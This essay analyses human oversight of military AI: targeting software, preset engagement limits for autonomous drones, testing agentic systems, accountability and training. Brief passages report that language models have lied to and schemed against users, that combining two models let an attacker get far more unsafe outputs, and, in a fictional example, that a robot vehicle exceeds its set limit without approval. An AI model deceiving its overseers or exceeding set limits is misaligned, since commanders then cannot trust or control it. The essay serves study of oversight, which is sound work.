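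No commander could have reviewed all of that output. Spending ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would take almost 17 hours. Somebody, or more likely other software, has to choose the few solutions that a person sees, and that choice may matter more than the final approval.

The software outperformed people more clearly in the third trial, in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were viable. The best of six AI tools reached 97%, and the tools were up to 90% faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* says the software took tens of seconds.

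The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. It set the best tool against the human participants as a whole. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Participants had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand and often forgot details under pressure, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted the same material so that its software could use all of it. In a real command post, people would have known their equipment and data better.

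The trial is still good evidence that software can draft plans faster than people, and sometimes better, when the problem is new and the data are clean. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting options is one of 13 steps in producing a plan. The reported results also don't show whether a person could have spotted the 3% of the best tool's plans that were not viable, as an approver would have to do.

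### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American commanders used such software at full scale in their campaign against Iran, which hit more than 13,000 targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack and with what weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

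People still approved the strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. The military has not said how long commanders then took to decide. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have an average of 86 seconds for each, but several people probably shared the work, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

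Investigators have most closely examined the strike on the school in Minab on the first day. By 2016 a fence separated the building from the naval base next to it. In later satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026), the watchtowers are gone, a sports field is painted on the asphalt and the walls are painted pink and blue. But the coding that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to US Central Command still labelled the building a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in a 2019 note, which never reached the planners because the systems were not connected.

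CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment of the Iran school strike took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, leaders had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command received that investigation's findings in April but let only a handful of officers see the details, so other commanders still attacking Iran could learn little from them. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would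 withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

The role of AI is much less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command declined to comment on it. Bloomberg reported that investigators partly blamed reliance on AI, but sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human error.

| Claim about Minab | Evidence |
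|---|---|
| An American weapon hit the school | The military's own early assessments, as reported by CNN |
| Old data labelled the school as military | Preliminary findings, described by people briefed on them |
| Commanders ignored software warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three unnamed sources |
| Reliance on AI contributed | Disputed between news reports |
| Approvers had too little time to notice | Inference |

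If the sources are right about the warnings, people made both kinds of mistake in one strike by trusting a label in a database and rejecting sound advice to check it. More seconds to approve the strike would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at a recent picture.

Semafor gives a better reason to worry about AI here, which is that automation lets a force carry out more strikes. If one target in 1,000 were wrong, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. A force that could process only a tenth as many targets would make one or two.

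### Authority without understanding

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that people can keep the authority to decide while losing the ability to judge. As software takes over more of the work, it ranks and filters the information before anyone sees it. The pace of operations leaves less time to reflect, and people who have seen the system work well question it less. If commanders measure the results with data from the same system, a mistake may look like a success.

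Annett and Giordano's argument is plausible, but they call the cognitive effects "measurable" without offering any measurements. They also overstate Directive 3000.09, writing that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements when it requires only appropriate human judgement. The problem is also older than AI, since the captain of the Vincennes had full authority in 1988 but misunderstood the situation.

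Faster software can give commanders more time to think. If a plan that took 19 minutes now takes two, a commander can strike 17 minutes sooner or spend some of those minutes checking the plan. In the launcher example, software saved 57 minutes of preparation, so a five-minute check would still leave the force 52 minutes ahead. Whether commanders make such checks depends largely on whether their superiors reward them for the number of targets they hit.

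### Would a minimum decision time help?

The main objection to ARI's five-second minimum is that it would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engaged at machine speed. ARI accepts this, but replies that American systems already cope with delays from slow data links, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. The reply is only partly convincing, because the new delay would come on top of the existing ones.

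ARI argues against a much longer minimum by citing research in which combat identification got worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. That finding concerns stale data, though, and an operator who watches a live picture for ten seconds has newer information at the end than at the start. ARI does say that five seconds is a floor, and that commanders could require longer where there are many civilians or a mistake could not be undone.

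The accidents suggest that the floor would rarely matter. The captain of the Vincennes had 44 times as long as the floor, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about 12 times as long. The proposal's exemption for defensive systems would also be hard to apply, because it would depend on identifying the threat correctly, and the Patriot and Gettysburg crews all wrongly believed that they were facing incoming missiles.

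## Can commanders set the limits before the mission instead of approving each action?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had to judge whether an aircraft was hostile in the last minutes or seconds before they fired. Commanders could do much of that judging before a mission by setting the area, the duration, the permitted targets, the conditions for stopping and what the system does if it loses contact. The system would then act within those limits without approval for each action. Setting the limits might take hours, but the delay would come before the mission, so it wouldn't give a target time to escape.

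Planned air strikes already work roughly this way, with limits set before the mission, but their crews know which target they will hit. The commander of an autonomous system approves only a description of targets.

### Automatic modes in ship and missile defence

Navies have set limits in advance for decades. The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers has several modes, and the crew choose among them before a threat appears. In the manual mode, operators direct each engagement. In the semi-automatic mode, the software calculates how to hit the target and an operator decides whether to fire. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the crew's preset criteria, such as speed, altitude and heading, unless somebody stops it. A captain might choose that mode under missile attack in the open ocean but avoid it in a strait with many airliners overhead.

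Automatic modes suit this task partly because it demands speed. A missile skimming the waves at twice the speed of sound may come over a ship's radar horizon 27 kilometres away, about 40 seconds before it hits. The task is also narrow. Few other things fly that low and fast towards a warship, few civilians are nearby, and the crew sit beside the switch that stops the firing. A false alarm usually wastes only ammunition. The worst exceptions involve aircraft. In the Patriot accidents, the limits set in advance were the criteria for recognising a missile, and they were too broad.

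Some offensive weapons also attack only a narrow range of targets. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites Israel's Harpy, which circles until it finds enemy air defences, and the American LRASM missile, which recognises warships by their appearance, heat and radar profile. Warships are easier to identify than many targets on land, where a launcher under trees can look like a farmer's lorry.

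### Petraeus and Flanagan's proposal

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded forces in Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan want to extend the use of preset limits to whole formations of attacking machines. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), treats autonomy mainly as a problem of designing command. Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that jamming will cut the link within minutes, so success depends on how the drones were programmed beforehand. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations of drones, ground vehicles and sensors to eventually operate this way from launch.

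The commander would set the usual limits on area, time and targets, list prohibited actions, and decide which actions need a person's confirmation. In the proposal's example, machines may strike enemy armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but need confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would still decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population and whether a strike serves political aims. While the communications link works, they could also redirect the machines or call them back.

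The 500-metre rule would cause little delay in open country but a lot in a town. A circle of that radius covers 0.79 square kilometres. If a town of 10 square kilometres has 12 schools and hospitals scattered at random, the circles cover about 60% of it, so most targets there would still need a person's approval. The rule also leaves out homes, such as the farmhouse in the launcher example. If it included them, the circles would cover practically the whole town.

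Petraeus and Flanagan predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but in their main combat example, direct human control succeeded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reportedly made the first attack using only unmanned systems. Pilots in separate places watched shared video, coordinated each step themselves and lost no machines to jamming. However, the brigade had planned its communications carefully, and other units may not manage the same.

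James Lacey predicts in Small Wars Journal that in a war between militaries with artificial general intelligence, a side that slows down for a human will have its forces shattered. This might be true of a cyber attack that lasts seconds, but if a drone needs ten minutes to reach its target, the commander can confirm the strike while the drone is in the air.

The US military also has no joint doctrine for commanding such formations. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, long enough for Ukraine to update its drone software about 32 times. Petraeus and Flanagan would let theatre commanders publish interim guidance instead of waiting. According to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), less than 2% of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare would go to doctrine and integration, and the two men want Congress to reserve at least 5% for doctrine, training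 and force design. They also complained in their essay that no major command had the job of writing the doctrine. Livingstone (2026) reports in *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* that Petraeus has since praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The essay does not settle which rank should write the limits. If a division writes them, a platoon leader may have little to do except watch the machines and ask for them to be called back.

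### How would a machine follow a commander's intent?

Annett and Giordano, who warned that software ranks and filters information before anyone sees it, think human approval comes too late if it covers only the final strike. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they call the usual demand for human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". But requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that automation provides.

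Synthesized command and control is a proposal to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings that affect every step. The proposal uses the mathematics of signals to separate the system's behaviour into slow and fast components. The slow components include its purpose and policy limits, which should hardly change during a mission. The fast components are reactions to what a drone has just seen. The system's actual behaviour S(f) is the result of a weighting function W(f) applied to its own tendencies A(f), where f is the frequency of change. A commander might weaken fast reactions near a border and strengthen them during a missile attack.

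This is still closer to an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a rule of engagement or what weight a farmhouse should get. Weightings can also allow a strike that a firm limit would prevent. Suppose software adds 10 points for destroying a launcher, subtracts 2 for each expected civilian death, and fires if the score is positive. With four expected deaths in the farmhouse, the score is 2, so it fires. A limit of zero expected civilian deaths would stop the strike however valuable the launcher was.

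An earlier version of the model, in Annett and Giordano's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), gave front-line leaders a clearer job. Annett and Giordano required human approval to designate and engage targets, and accepted some delay in return for better judgement. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the limits, and supervisors in the field would stay in contact and could override or halt the system. The 2026 version relies more on design and configuration, and is vague about who in the field can stop a machine.

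Hepworth and colleagues propose that people command machines by setting intent and limits, a model they call meaningful human command. The commander gives ordinary orders and remains accountable for the result. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust threatens to reveal the vehicle, it slows down without asking, adding 2–3% to the journey. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for a decision, but its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards.

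The "yes and no" ratings in Hepworth and colleagues' comparison of machines with human subordinates came from a 2020 study. Based on the story, they change the ratings for understanding, intent, orders and initiative to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. The story is weak evidence for these changes because they decided how the vehicle in it would behave.

The story also shows why a commander must say which limits are firm. Relaxing the 5% limit made sense when waiting could have killed the patient. An attack drone that reasoned the same way might relax a limit on civilian harm because it had lost contact and its mission was urgent. Hepworth and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, Devitt's (2023) advance control directives, which are modelled on medical directives. In a medical directive, patients state beforehand what treatment they would accept if they became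 unable to speak. A commander would likewise specify bounded actions for a range of situations.

Meaningful human command leaves many decisions to the front-line leader. The commander in the story states the purpose, chooses among three routes, sets the thresholds and answers the vehicle's questions.

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) also proposes treating AI agents as subordinates, but would have them qualify task by task. Test records show that an AI model can succeed at a long task and still fail a short one. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Under this approach, a drone qualified to find tanks in a desert would have to qualify separately to find them in a town.

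Six successes are not many if failure could kill somebody. Even an agent that fails 39% of the time has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding six times in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row.

Nichols's own experience comes from running dozens of agents in a basement as a hobby. They look for underpriced computer hardware to buy before resellers get it, and keep working when their commander is unreachable. Mistakes in this test of delegation are cheap, because a bad purchase costs some money and Nichols can probably resell the part. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives reasons not to take the comparison with human subordinates too far: language models fail in novel ways, are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and have lied to and schemed against their users. An agent's qualification record is less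 reliable if the agent can deceive the people who compile it.

Nichols argues that commanders own all authority and risk because an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions. A front-line leader would therefore have to know which tasks each agent had qualified to do, and would be blamed for assigning it any others.

### A two-hour mission

Suppose a company commander has the use of 12 autonomous drones from 6 a.m. to 8 a.m. to protect the company's advance up a valley. Six are scouts, four carry explosives and two carry jammers. Their operating area is 6 kilometres long and ends 2 kilometres short of a border. The brigade has agreed in advance to divide authority as follows.

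| Action | Reversible? | Expected civilian harm | Risk of escalation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area, follow vehicles, relay messages | Yes | None | Low | Drones |
| Jam an enemy drone approaching the company | Yes | Very low | Low | Drones |
| Ram an enemy drone that keeps coming | No | Very low, from debris | Low | Drones, but any platoon leader can stop them |
| Strike an armoured vehicle moving along the eastern corridor, over 500 metres from any building | No | None | Low | Drones |
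| Strike a launcher or lorry over 500 metres from any building | No | Low but uncertain, because it may be a civilian vehicle | Low | Company commander |
| Strike anything within 500 metres of a building | No | Possible deaths | Moderate | Brigade or division, depending on the estimate |
| Cross the border, even just to look | Partly | None | High | Above division |

Who should decide depends on a combination of whether the action can be reversed, what harm it is likely to do, and whether it could start a crisis. Ramming an enemy drone is irreversible, but that drone is the only likely loss. A scout drone that crosses the border can turn back and will probably hurt nobody, but its flight could start a crisis, and no company commander should take that risk.

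If the drones lose contact, they may continue with the actions in the first four rows for ten minutes, after which the attack drones return. Any action that needs a person's approval is forbidden until the link comes back. The company commander can shrink the area, shorten the mission or stop it at any time, but only the brigade can extend it.

Suppose the drones find ten targets. Five are armoured vehicles that they may strike without asking, three need one minute each from the company commander, and two need the full 30 minutes of senior approvals. The average wait is 6.3 minutes, instead of 30 if every strike needed senior approval. If the company commander also had to approve the armoured vehicles, at a minute each, the average would rise only to 6.8. Most of the time saved therefore comes from delegating approval to the company commander rather than to the drones. The drones' own authority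 matters mainly when jamming cuts the link, because drones that needed approval could not strike at all.

### A surprise in the corridor

At 7:10, jamming cuts the link. Four minutes later, three armoured vehicles enter the far end of the corridor, 6 kilometres from the company. They are moving, no building is within 500 metres, and the drones have been out of contact for less than ten minutes, so the limits permit a strike. But about twenty villagers are riding on top. They found the vehicles abandoned and are using them to escape the fighting.

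The current limits include no rule about passengers, so the drones attack. Under synthesized command and control, the result depends on whether the designers made the system account for people riding on the outside of a vehicle. A machine acting on the commander's intent might hold back, because killing villagers does nothing to protect the company, but similar freedom let the evacuation vehicle exceed its limit. Under Nichols's approach, the commander should have asked whether the drones had ever passed qualification tests involving vehicles carrying civilians.

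It would help to add a simple rule that the drones may use their own judgement to do less than the limits permit, but never more. If they detect something the mission description doesn't mention, they hold fire, keep watching and try to report it.

There is time here to get the commander's decision. At 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicles need 12 minutes to reach the company. A scout flying at 90 kilometres an hour could leave a jammed area 3 kilometres wide in two minutes and send the commander a picture. If the commander took a minute to decide and the scout took two minutes to carry back the order, it would reach the attack drones after five minutes, leaving seven to act on it.

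The rule works only if the drones notice the people, and the enemy could exploit it by tying dummies to its tanks. The dummies would give the enemy about five more minutes, which is tolerable in this valley but might not be if the vehicles were a minute away.

A real surprise of this sort came in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. *Army of None* explains that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the false alarm, and that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. Petrov's doubt led to less force, the direction the extra rule allows.

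### Can anyone write and test good enough limits?

The villagers were in danger because "armoured vehicle moving along the corridor" was a stand-in for "enemy who threatens the company". Any limit that software can check will be such a stand-in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check an agent's proposed actions against written rules and block those that break them. It points out that a mission goal in plain language is less specific than anything testers can prove. Testers might prove that the software never releases a weapon within 500 metres of a building on its map, but they can't prove that it will protect the company without needless harm, so people would still have to judge that.

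It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has interpreted its orders correctly. Richard and colleagues note that when a planning agent changes its priorities, its output can look the same whether it is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has misinterpreted the commander's intent.

Conditions change after the commander sets the limits. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of an event that makes those limits unsafe, such as a family returning to an empty house. The chance is about 10% over two hours, but 71% over 24 hours. A short duration is therefore one of the most useful limits, and one of the easiest to enforce. However, a short duration doesn't help if the information was out of date at the start. With the targeting data used at Minab, the software would have treated the school as a military building, so its 500-metre check might never have applied.

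Testing is harder still for AI agents that plan, remember and pass work to other agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which these agents weaken. In one example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test might treat both moves as the same kind of action and try only one, although the second could lose the battle.

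Memory is another problem, because an agent that carries conclusions from one watch to the next may behave differently than it did when it passed the test, even though nobody has changed the software. Combining agents can also create new faults. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them.

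Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims about a particular role in stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds each car is designed for. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy will try to push the system outside the conditions of its tests. Richard and colleagues ran no tests themselves and mostly infer these problems from published methods. Classified programmes may already do better. The drones in the valley should be easier to test than an agent that plans a campaign, especially if they start each mission with an empty memory.

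An enemy may also learn the limits. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), false data, deceptive inputs and jamming can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. An enemy who worked out the 500-metre rule could park launchers beside a school. The rule in the table requires approval for the strike instead of forbidding it, so a senior commander could still decide to wait, follow the launcher or use another weapon. Changing some of the limits between missions would also make them harder to exploit.

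### Who is responsible for the limits?

If the drones had killed the villagers, several people could have blamed one another. The designers trained the software on vehicles without passengers, the testers passed it, the brigade delegated the authority and the company commander accepted the corridor. Annett and Giordano extend responsibility to the design of the system as well as individual decisions. Hepworth and colleagues respond to fears of an accountability gap by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That is true, but a long chain can make it hard to establish whose decision caused the deaths.

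Nichols's rule that the commander is responsible for every risk is clearer, but it could be unfair. A captain who receives the drones half an hour before the mission can't inspect their training data. The captain would still have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, and so needs to know what the testers did and did not try.

Richard and colleagues suggest assigning a named owner and an expiry condition to any uncertainty that testing can't remove. In the valley example, the record might state that the brigade approved the corridor until 8 a.m. based on that morning's images, and that nobody had tested the drones on vehicles carrying civilians. A captain who read this and still let the drones strike without approving each strike would bear much of the blame. If the warning was missing, more of the blame would fall on the testers and on whoever cleared the drones for use. The captain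 would also need the right to refuse part of the authority offered, for example by requiring personal approval for every strike on a vehicle and accepting that the drones could not attack while the link was down.

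## What training does supervising autonomous systems require?

Suppose a brigade gives a captain 12 autonomous drones and a written warning that nobody has tested them on vehicles carrying civilians. To act on that warning, the captain has to anticipate how such vehicles might appear, decide whether to personally approve strikes that might involve them, and write the restriction so that the software applies it correctly. Skill at flying drones won't help with this, but the US Army's new drone courses mostly teach soldiers to fly, build and repair the aircraft. Much less of the published training covers decisions like these.

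### Which skills does a supervisor need?

A supervisor needs tactical judgement even when the software identifies a target correctly. For example, shelling a real launcher in open country at 6 a.m. may be a mistake because the shots would reveal the guns an hour before the main attack.

Supervisors also need to know how a system fails. A platoon leader should know, for example, that the software confuses tractors with launchers at dusk, but doesn't need to know the theory of image recognition. The people on duty aboard the Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment was down.

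Stating intent and limits precisely matters more with machines than with people. A sergeant told to cover a road will not fire on a school bus, but a machine may unless somebody has ruled it out. Petraeus and Flanagan say that American training does not yet produce leaders who can turn their intent into instructions a machine can execute, according to Small Wars Journal. In one inexpensive exercise, a leader would write the limits for a mission and an instructor would look for the most harmful action they still allow. An instructor might well have thought of the villagers riding on armoured vehicles.

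Leaders need some legal training because the legal duty to take precautions passes to them along with the authority to strike. They have to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and recognise which cases to refer to a headquarters that has a lawyer.

Deciding when to override is hard because overriding a correct machine can also cause harm. A leader has good grounds if data from another sensor conflicts with the software's output, if the situation matches one of the software's known weaknesses, or if the leader has information that the software lacks. Vague unease is a reason to check again when there is time.

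Finally, a unit must be able to keep fighting when it loses the system or the network. Its leader must be able to direct artillery by voice and map, and must remember what the drones will do by themselves once the link fails. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Petraeus and Flanagan want training in operating with poor communications and education for commanders of "programmed, software-defined subordinates".

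### Who needs to learn what?

| Role | Main job | What to practise most |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Run one system or a few | Handling the equipment, spotting faults, stopping it quickly |
| Front-line leader | Set limits on the spot and approve some strikes | Tactical judgement, overriding, fighting without the network |
| Staff officer | Prepare options, estimates and limits | Checking software's drafts and the age of its data |
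| Senior commander | Decide who may approve what | Stating intent, accepting risk, leaving subordinates alone |

Leaving subordinates alone may be the hardest of these to teach. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Major Robert Rose argues that the US Army promotes mission command in its doctrine but trains its commanders to centralise. Outside the Army's main training centres, units seldom hold large exercises against a thinking opponent. They concentrate on live firing at targets that don't react, which rewards detailed central planning. Computer exercises have a similar effect because simulated subordinates never think for themselves.

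Rose recommends that commanders work out before a battle which decisions they will have to make and what information each one needs. Headquarters can then ignore everything else, and a commander who has done this has little to do during the fight. Rose's examples are Moltke, who read a book during critical movements of the Franco-Prussian War, and William Slim, a British general of the Second World War, who told his staff never to wake him during his eight hours of sleep. Neither had live video of a platoon, so a modern general needs more restraint than they did. An exercise could build that restraint by withholding the video from headquarters for a day.

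Rose points out that commanders can decide in seconds while their staffs spend hours on the documents that turn a decision into orders. When a commander redirects reconnaissance, for example, an intelligence team may need well over an hour to revise the schedule that assigns its sensors. A team in the 11th Airborne Division built an AI tool to draft the new schedule. Staff officers who use such tools spend less time drafting but have to become good at finding mistakes in documents they did not write.

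### Jensen and Kwon's programme

Jensen and Kwon proposed a training programme for the whole US Army in March 2025. It starts with data literacy, on the principle of "all getting some, with some experts getting all". Every soldier would learn what data is, how AI uses it and how an enemy can manipulate it. Senior leaders and staff would study more advanced material later.

Soldiers of every specialty would also have to learn tactics. Jensen and Kwon complain that no required online course lets soldiers show that they understand how the Army fights, and that soldiers get few chances to play tactical decision games with AI. In these games, leaders must respond to a situation within a time limit and then defend their decision. Adding AI would let instructors include plausible but wrong recommendations.

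Their most ambitious proposal is to simulate battles that reproduce the volume and speed of software's recommendations and the consequences of following them. Commanders and staffs could then practise continually at their home bases instead of waiting for a big exercise. The Army would record their decisions so that machines could learn what soldiers mean by an order.

Jensen and Kwon want this repetition to help leaders trust what the software produces. But leaders who supervise the software also need to know when to distrust it, so the simulations should teach that too.

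Rose is much more sceptical of simulations. In the Army's large computer exercises, soldiers do not sleep and logistics are simplified, so Rose thinks AI models trained on the results would be useless. This objection is stronger for a simulated campaign than for a single approval, because a platoon leader judging a drone image in a real war would also be looking at a screen. Simulation is therefore probably better suited to practising overrides than to teaching a division how to fight.

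### What does West Point teach?

Mark Federovich, Jessica Caddell and Jeffrey Scott, officers who run parts of West Point's military training, describe its approach in the Modern War Institute collection. Their model is the US Army's schools between the world wars, where officers made mistakes in deliberately difficult map exercises, received feedback and tried again.

Cadets now study Chinese doctrine and play repeated wargames, such as a conflict in the Taiwan Strait, in which their plans fail and they have to adjust. They train with drones and in virtual environments that confront them with uncertainty and too much information. They also learn to lead when communications are poor or manipulated by an enemy. Instructors use the simulations to study how much information a leader can handle and when technology becomes a burden.

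The Vanguard Initiative is a selective programme in which cadets interested in the infantry train in the field while others join virtually as aviators, tank crews or engineers. Every mission is part of one larger campaign, so a platoon's decision can cause problems for others. This gives future lieutenants a reason to care about the wider situation that senior commanders see.

Federovich, Caddell and Scott report no test results, so their essay does not show that Vanguard cadets make better decisions than other cadets. Experiments with automated systems do give some support to the training's use of controlled failure.

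### What courses exist?

The largest American effort trains operators. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the US Army trains about 30 soldiers a week in Arizona for its drone specialty, 15X. At that rate, it would train roughly 1,500 a year. Soldiers in other jobs can attend the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, which begins with three weeks of classes on commercial drones, according to Task & Purpose.

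A much smaller group learns to adapt the technology. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes an 18-week course for Army special operations forces whose first class graduated on May 29, 2026. Students study networks, sensors, machine learning and the radio spectrum, and build and modify robots for air, land and water. The course ends with a two-week exercise against a live opponent who is free to choose any action. The special operations school distinguishes these integrators from operators, who take a separate course in flying and maintaining drones.

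The Army has also created a warrant officer specialty, the robotics technician (390A). Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and most officers. The first ten robotics technicians graduated on October 2, 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Their training covers drones and defences against them, software engineering, electronic warfare and AI (Federal News Network, 2025, *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers*). The Army wants to place them in brigades and special forces groups (DefenseScoop, 2025), and they will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The active Army has roughly 30 combat brigades, so there are not yet enough graduates for each brigade to have one.

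The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) describes a new specialist field, 49B, in which officers will receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems. The first selection began in January 2026. These officers will be valuable on a staff, but most people who supervise machines in combat will not be AI specialists.

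An infantry lieutenant could not easily take the 18-week course. Lieutenants often lead a platoon for only 12 to 18 months, so the course would take up between a quarter and a third of that time. A realistic plan would give every lieutenant a short course in supervision and put a specialist at brigade level.

The Marine Corps has concentrated on more senior officers. *The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026), by the president of Marine Corps University and one of its professors, describes how they have moved part of the teaching into classified rooms, where majors can study real weapons, plans and threats. The university is expanding its wargames and its "battle labs", in which students work on problems for operational commands. It also plans classes on how AI models work and which problems they can and cannot solve. A pilot programme tested whether students could write a commander's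 estimate (an assessment of the situation and the options) with little time and a lot of uncertainty.

Tracy and Jensen say it is too early to judge the reforms, though they find the first signs encouraging. They consider reports from the graduates' later commanders the real measure. That standard is sensible, but the reports will take years to gather, and commanders may find it hard to tell what the school contributed.

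Ukraine trains people much faster. By mid-2023 the government's Army of Drones programme had trained about 10,000 operators, many of them at private and volunteer schools, and a pilot of small attack drones can often finish basic training in several weeks. Jensen and Kwon note that Ukraine also trains air-defence crews in simulated environments. Lessons from the front reach the schools quickly because the front is close and the drones change constantly. Russia goes further in combining training with combat, through its Rubicon centre, founded in 2024, which fields its own drone units, develops tactics and trains other crews. Both countries mainly need more skilled operators, so their training numbers are weak evidence of how well a captain would set limits for machines that choose their own targets.

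### The new commands

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that each military department will also introduce new occupational specialties to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path. Units lose expertise if soldiers who learn to supervise machines have to leave the field to be promoted. An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command. It also aims to move decisions and money for buying equipment closer to front-line units, but this does not concern engagement authority.

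A memorandum of November 30 set the deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- By December 4, 2026, the team was to give the services directions on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, it should consult Congress about the command's powers.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon should send President Trump its choice of commander.
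- By October 1, 2027, the command should reach its initial operating capability.

If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate the powers already available. None of these milestones sets a standard for the leaders who will supervise the machines. The services would probably write most of the courses, and each will have its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

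The Army ordered its own version, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), a day after Hegseth's speech. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the memorandum that created it. *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a three-star general will lead the command, which takes over the Army's existing Futures and Concepts Command. Some of the new robotics technicians will join experimental units that FASCOM supports, and Fort Rucker will become a centre of expertise for autonomous drones.

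FASCOM's first task is to develop autonomous formations for the corps, including artillery and watercraft units. A corps is several echelons above a platoon, so the early lessons may concern generals and their staffs more than front-line leaders. Lieutenants and sergeants in the experimental units could correct this by helping to write the training.

### How much money goes to training?

According to Small Wars Journal, Petraeus and Flanagan complain that less than 2% of the $54.6 billion request for fiscal 2027, or at most about $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration. They want 5%, or about $2.7 billion, to go to doctrine, training and force design.

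The two percentages cover different things, so the gap is not exactly $1.6 billion, and the services may also pay for some drone training out of their ordinary budgets. The growth rate is stronger evidence for the complaint. The request is a 24,000% increase on the previous year, which implies that the previous figure was roughly $230 million. A factory may be able to expand quickly with an increase that large, but the Army can't produce experienced instructors at the same rate.

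Petraeus and Flanagan cite the Predator drone, which the Air Force bought in growing numbers during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each drone needed about 150 people to support it, and the Air Force took years to train enough of them. Autonomous drones should need far fewer operators per aircraft, but a commander may still need a good supervisor for each separate mission. A force with too few supervisors may give each of them more drones than one person can follow.

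### Does training reduce automation bias?

Training probably reduces automation bias, but it has not eliminated it in experiments. West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than other young people did, but the two groups may have differed before the cadets enrolled, so the comparison can't show whether training was the cause.

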